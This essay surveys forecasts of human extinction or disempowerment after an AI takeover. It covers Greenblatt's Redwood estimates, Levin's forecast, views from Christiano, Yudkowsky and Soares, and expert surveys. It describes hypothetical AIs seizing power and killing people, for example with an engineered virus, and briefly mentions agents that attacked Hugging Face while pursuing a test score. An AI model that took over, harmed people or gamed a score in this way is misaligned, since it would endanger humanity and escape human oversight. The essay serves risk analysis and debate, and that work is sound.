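| Rivals can detect and stop fast growth on Earth, and at least one with bargaining power cares about people | People survive without control, and other species may too |
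| Rivals can stop one another, but none cares about people | People survive only where rules made for machines happen to protect them |
| AIs obey human owners who compete with one another | A few owners may keep power while most people gradually lose influence |

Slower growth would make the outcome in the third row more likely than the one in the second. If industries doubled every week, a group that paused for a month would fall from a 50 per cent share to 5 per cent, and a cheat could outgrow 99 rivals combined in seven weeks. If they doubled every year, the same pause would lower the group's share by less than two percentage points, and the rivals would have more than six years to stop the cheat.

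## How likely are extinction, survival and loss of power?

A forecast of what superintelligent machines will do to people combines the chance that people lose control with the chance of each outcome if they do. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 per cent. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt guesses that about a quarter of takeovers would end in human extinction. Multiplying these estimates gives about a 9 per cent chance that humanity dies out because of a takeover in the next ten years. Somebody who gave takeover only a 9 per cent chance, but thought it would always cause extinction, would reach the same figure while disagreeing with Greenblatt about how likely free machines are to leave people alive.

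### Greenblatt's estimate

In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates only the second number. He assumes that a takeover has happened, and he leaves out cases where AIs gained their power through deals with people that the AIs mostly kept. He defines extinction as the takeover causing every human to die within 300 years, and he considers three ways this could happen.

- The industrial expansion kills everyone in 15 per cent of takeovers. Greenblatt gets there from his 85 per cent chance that AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. In a further 10 per cent of takeovers, the expansion kills a large share of humanity but not everyone.
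- The AIs want people dead, or want to change them so much that Greenblatt counts it as death. He gives this a 4 per cent chance of causing extinction. Training data is full of humans, so an AI might end up with strange preferences about them, but he expects most AIs to drop such specific wishes after thinking them over.
- The AIs kill people in order to win or keep power. If the expansion does not wipe out humanity, Greenblatt expects this to kill 25 per cent of people on average, and everyone in 5 per cent of cases.

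If the three dangers are independent, humanity has a 78 per cent chance of escaping all of them (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95). That leaves a 22 per cent chance of extinction, which Greenblatt rounds to about 25 per cent.

In the other 75 per cent of takeovers, where humanity survives, he thinks about 35 per cent of people die on average. He doesn't explain that figure, but it roughly fits his other estimates. They imply that in these cases the expansion kills about 16 per cent of people, the struggle for power about 21 per cent, and hostile motives perhaps 3 per cent. A person's chance of surviving all three would then be 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97, or about 64 per cent, which means about 36 per cent of people would die.

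The expected share of people who die is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half. This is an average over very different futures, so it does not mean that Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill four billion people.

### The guess that matters most

The table shows how the chance of extinction changes when one input changes. For simplicity, it assumes that the expansion kills everyone if, and only if, the AIs have no motive to spare people. Greenblatt's figures fit this assumption, since he gives a 15 per cent chance both that the expansion kills everyone and that the AIs have no such motive.

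| Change to Greenblatt's inputs | Chance of extinction after a takeover |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| AIs want everyone dead in 8% of cases, not 4% | 26% |
| The struggle for power kills everyone in 10% of cases, not 5% | 27% |
| AIs have no motive to spare people in 30% of cases, not 15% | 36% |
| The struggle for power kills everyone in 50% of cases | 59% |
| AIs have no motive to spare people in 85 to 90% of cases | 86 to 91% |

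The last row uses the figures of the reader who saw only a 10 to 15 per cent chance that the machines would care even slightly. That change alone brings Greenblatt's estimate close to Yudkowsky and Soares's.

Part of the disagreement is about what slight care means. Another reader of the Redwood Research notes pointed out that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents will buy only peaches, rather than spend 1 per cent of their fruit budget on apples. An AI might similarly value having people in the world but value an extra galaxy more. Greenblatt replied that he means an AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources, however much it could otherwise do with them. He thinks this kind of care is fairly natural, because even people who try to do the most good would probably not kill a planet of aliens to gain one more galaxy. His critics answered that this may be a human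 habit that a superintelligence would not share.

Readers also thought 5 per cent was too low for the struggle for power. They argued that an AI only slightly cleverer than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and that once it had enough robots to do without people, an engineered virus would remove all these threats at once. Greenblatt replied that human coups are surprisingly bloodless, and that mass killing at an early stage could provoke a stronger response than quietly gathering power. As one reader noted, the comparison with coups is weak because people who seize a country usually want a population to rule. His second point is better, but it applies only while people can still respond.

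### Everyone or almost no one

John Clark Levin, who shares some of Greenblatt's approach, published a different forecast in 2026. It covers all futures with superintelligence, whether or not there is a takeover:

- a 29 per cent chance that humanity dies out, or that only a tiny remnant survives in something like a zoo
- an 8 per cent chance that superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people
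- a 63 per cent chance that it kills less than 1 per cent.

Levin adds that a takeover would kill about 89 per cent of people on average. He does not show how he gets this figure, so what follows is an inference. If half of humanity dies in the typical middle case, the expected deaths are 29 + 4 = 33 per cent of people. Dividing by the 37 per cent chance of the first two outcomes gives 89 per cent. The figure therefore fits only if nearly all of the remaining 63 per cent consists of futures without a takeover. If a third of those futures were takeovers that killed hardly anybody, the average would be only 57 per cent.

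Levin gives several reasons to doubt that a takeover would kill some people and spare the rest. People would fight back while machines boiled the oceans, and would either win early or give the AI a reason to exterminate them. An AI that killed billions by accident and kept the others alive would need to care enough to disempower people gently, but not enough to mind the deaths that followed.

Levin also argues that societies hold out until they suddenly collapse. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it is defeated. He compares this to air accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around half of the passengers. Finally, he expects some misaligned AIs to be irrational. Such an AI might turn on people even at great risk to itself, so people would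 not be safe just because it would lose little by sparing them.

The argument about resistance is good for an AI that is still fighting for power, but weaker for one that has already won and could keep people in shelters without fearing them. Passengers on an aircraft also share one hull, while humanity is spread over every continent. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population, with no effective medicine available, and European society carried on. The agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued a test score for days in an organised way, which looks more like single-mindedness than irrationality. Levin may still be right that a middle outcome is unlikely, but 8 per cent seems low.

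### Christiano, Yudkowsky and Soares

Paul Christiano's view of takeover is close to Greenblatt's. He wrote in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the chance of billions of deaths after a takeover was "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". In 2023 he also guessed that there was a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover and an 11 per cent chance that most people would die because of one, which is consistent with that estimate. He gave a further 9 per cent chance that most people would die for other reasons during or soon after the arrival of powerful AI, such as a more destructive war.

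Christiano may have changed his estimates since then. In September 2026 he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

Yudkowsky and Soares's near certainty that everyone will die is also conditional on somebody building a superintelligence. They want a worldwide ban and think people would survive if it worked. Soares is less certain about literal extinction than the title of their book suggests. In the discussion of his essay, he wrote that he was not arguing with high confidence against a small future for humanity in an alien zoo or on a spare asteroid. He had not thought much about such outcomes because he cares mainly about what happens to the rest of the universe.

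Carl Shulman objected that most people care much more about whether their families will be killed than about distant galaxies. He argued that people who want action on AI should not say death is nearly certain if it is not, just as climate campaigners should not claim that missing an emissions target will kill everybody.

### What the experts were asked

Public figures and surveys often seem to disagree because they answer different questions. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he thought AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*. He considers the risk from current models low, and the figure is his own, not Anthropic's, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 per cent did not seem unreasonable,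 but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The physicist Max Tegmark gave a much higher number in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, but it was for loss of control, and applied only if nobody restrains the race to build superintelligent robots.

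The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, describes the latest round, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to compile its list.

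The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees a similar question and published 59 people's answers. Most of these people had presumably gone into this work because they thought the risk was high.

Two more groups asked about smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts considered one world in which AI was still only a capable assistant by 2030 and another in which it matched or surpassed the best humans at mental and physical work. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative asked more than 270 experts about the next five years.

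| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans within a decade | More than 10% |
| Hinton | AI kills all humans within a decade | 10% is "not unreasonable" |
| Tegmark | People lose control within a few decades, if the race is unrestrained | "Way above 50%" |
| Summit attendees | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25%, mean 34% |
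| AI researchers | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | By 2100, an AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| MIT's experts | AI causes over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years, without more safeguards | 10% |

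Four of the answers are about 10 per cent, but they refer to very different outcomes. A disaster that killed a million people would leave more than 99.9 per cent of humanity alive.

The surveys of AI researchers and summit attendees combine extinction with disempowerment, so they cannot show how many respondents expect machines to leave humanity alive. One attendee put the probability of extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count people as disempowered if their considered preferences still had a major influence on the future.

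None of these questions was about other species either. When a reader asked Christiano about them, he thought many animals would very likely die if humans did, but he had no strong view about insects. An engineered disease that killed humans would probably be an exception.

### Low estimates

*against if anyone builds it everyone dies*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, gives a 2.6 per cent chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. This low estimate covers only misalignment. The paper also gives a chance of about 8 per cent that people will use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways.

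Joshua Achiam, who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, reportedly puts the chance that misaligned AI will kill everyone by 2032 at about one in a million. The person who reported this figure wanted to ask him why, and suggested several possible reasons. Achiam might think that human-level AI will not exist by then, that it could not take over, that misalignment would never become that serious, or that a takeover would leave some people alive. Only the last reason would support Schmidhuber's hope that free machines would spare us.

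Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told CBS News that today's systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. If she is right, people have more time, but that is no evidence of what a superintelligence would do once it existed.

A low forecast may also assume that people will act to reduce the risk. A reader of Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, noted that some optimists probably expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. If so, their low forecasts would not be an argument against a ban or restrictions.

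### What the numbers are worth

All these figures are people's judgements. They can't be checked against a track record, because superintelligent machines have never taken over. A weather forecaster, by contrast, can give a 30 per cent chance of rain on a hundred days and then count how often it rained.

Estimates vary enormously. In a forecasting tournament that asked about AI causing human extinction by 2100, experts and skilled forecasters gave answers ranging from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 per cent at the 95th, excluding the seven people who answered zero. In the AI Impacts survey, a quarter of researchers said 1 per cent or less and a quarter said 25 per cent or more. Hanania concludes that the field cannot agree on anything, so outsiders have no consensus to trust.

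Individuals' estimates also vary. Christiano has said he might answer 33 per cent one day and 66 the next, and that readers should treat his figures as having half a significant digit. In the discussion of Soares's essay, one participant first put the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people at 50 per cent, then at about a third, and later at about 20 per cent.

The wording of a question can also affect the answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how AI Impacts had framed the question about extinction in its previous survey. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate her methods because they misunderstand them. But her latest survey shows how sensitive such answers can be. Researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042.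 They gave even odds that every occupation would be automated by 2098, although the two questions sound much the same.

Forecasters can at least build a record on less extreme events. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when an AI-driven event would first kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance by 2050, and an even chance of happening by 2035 if it happened at all. People will eventually be able to check that forecast, although someone who predicts accidents well might still be wrong about superintelligence.

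Greenblatt, Levin and Christiano all say their disagreement about deaths after a takeover should barely affect what people do now. Greenblatt would not change his priorities if the chance of extinction after a takeover were 90 per cent instead of 10, since people would lose control of their future either way. Many researchers want to slow AI development even though they disagree about how likely these outcomes are. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.
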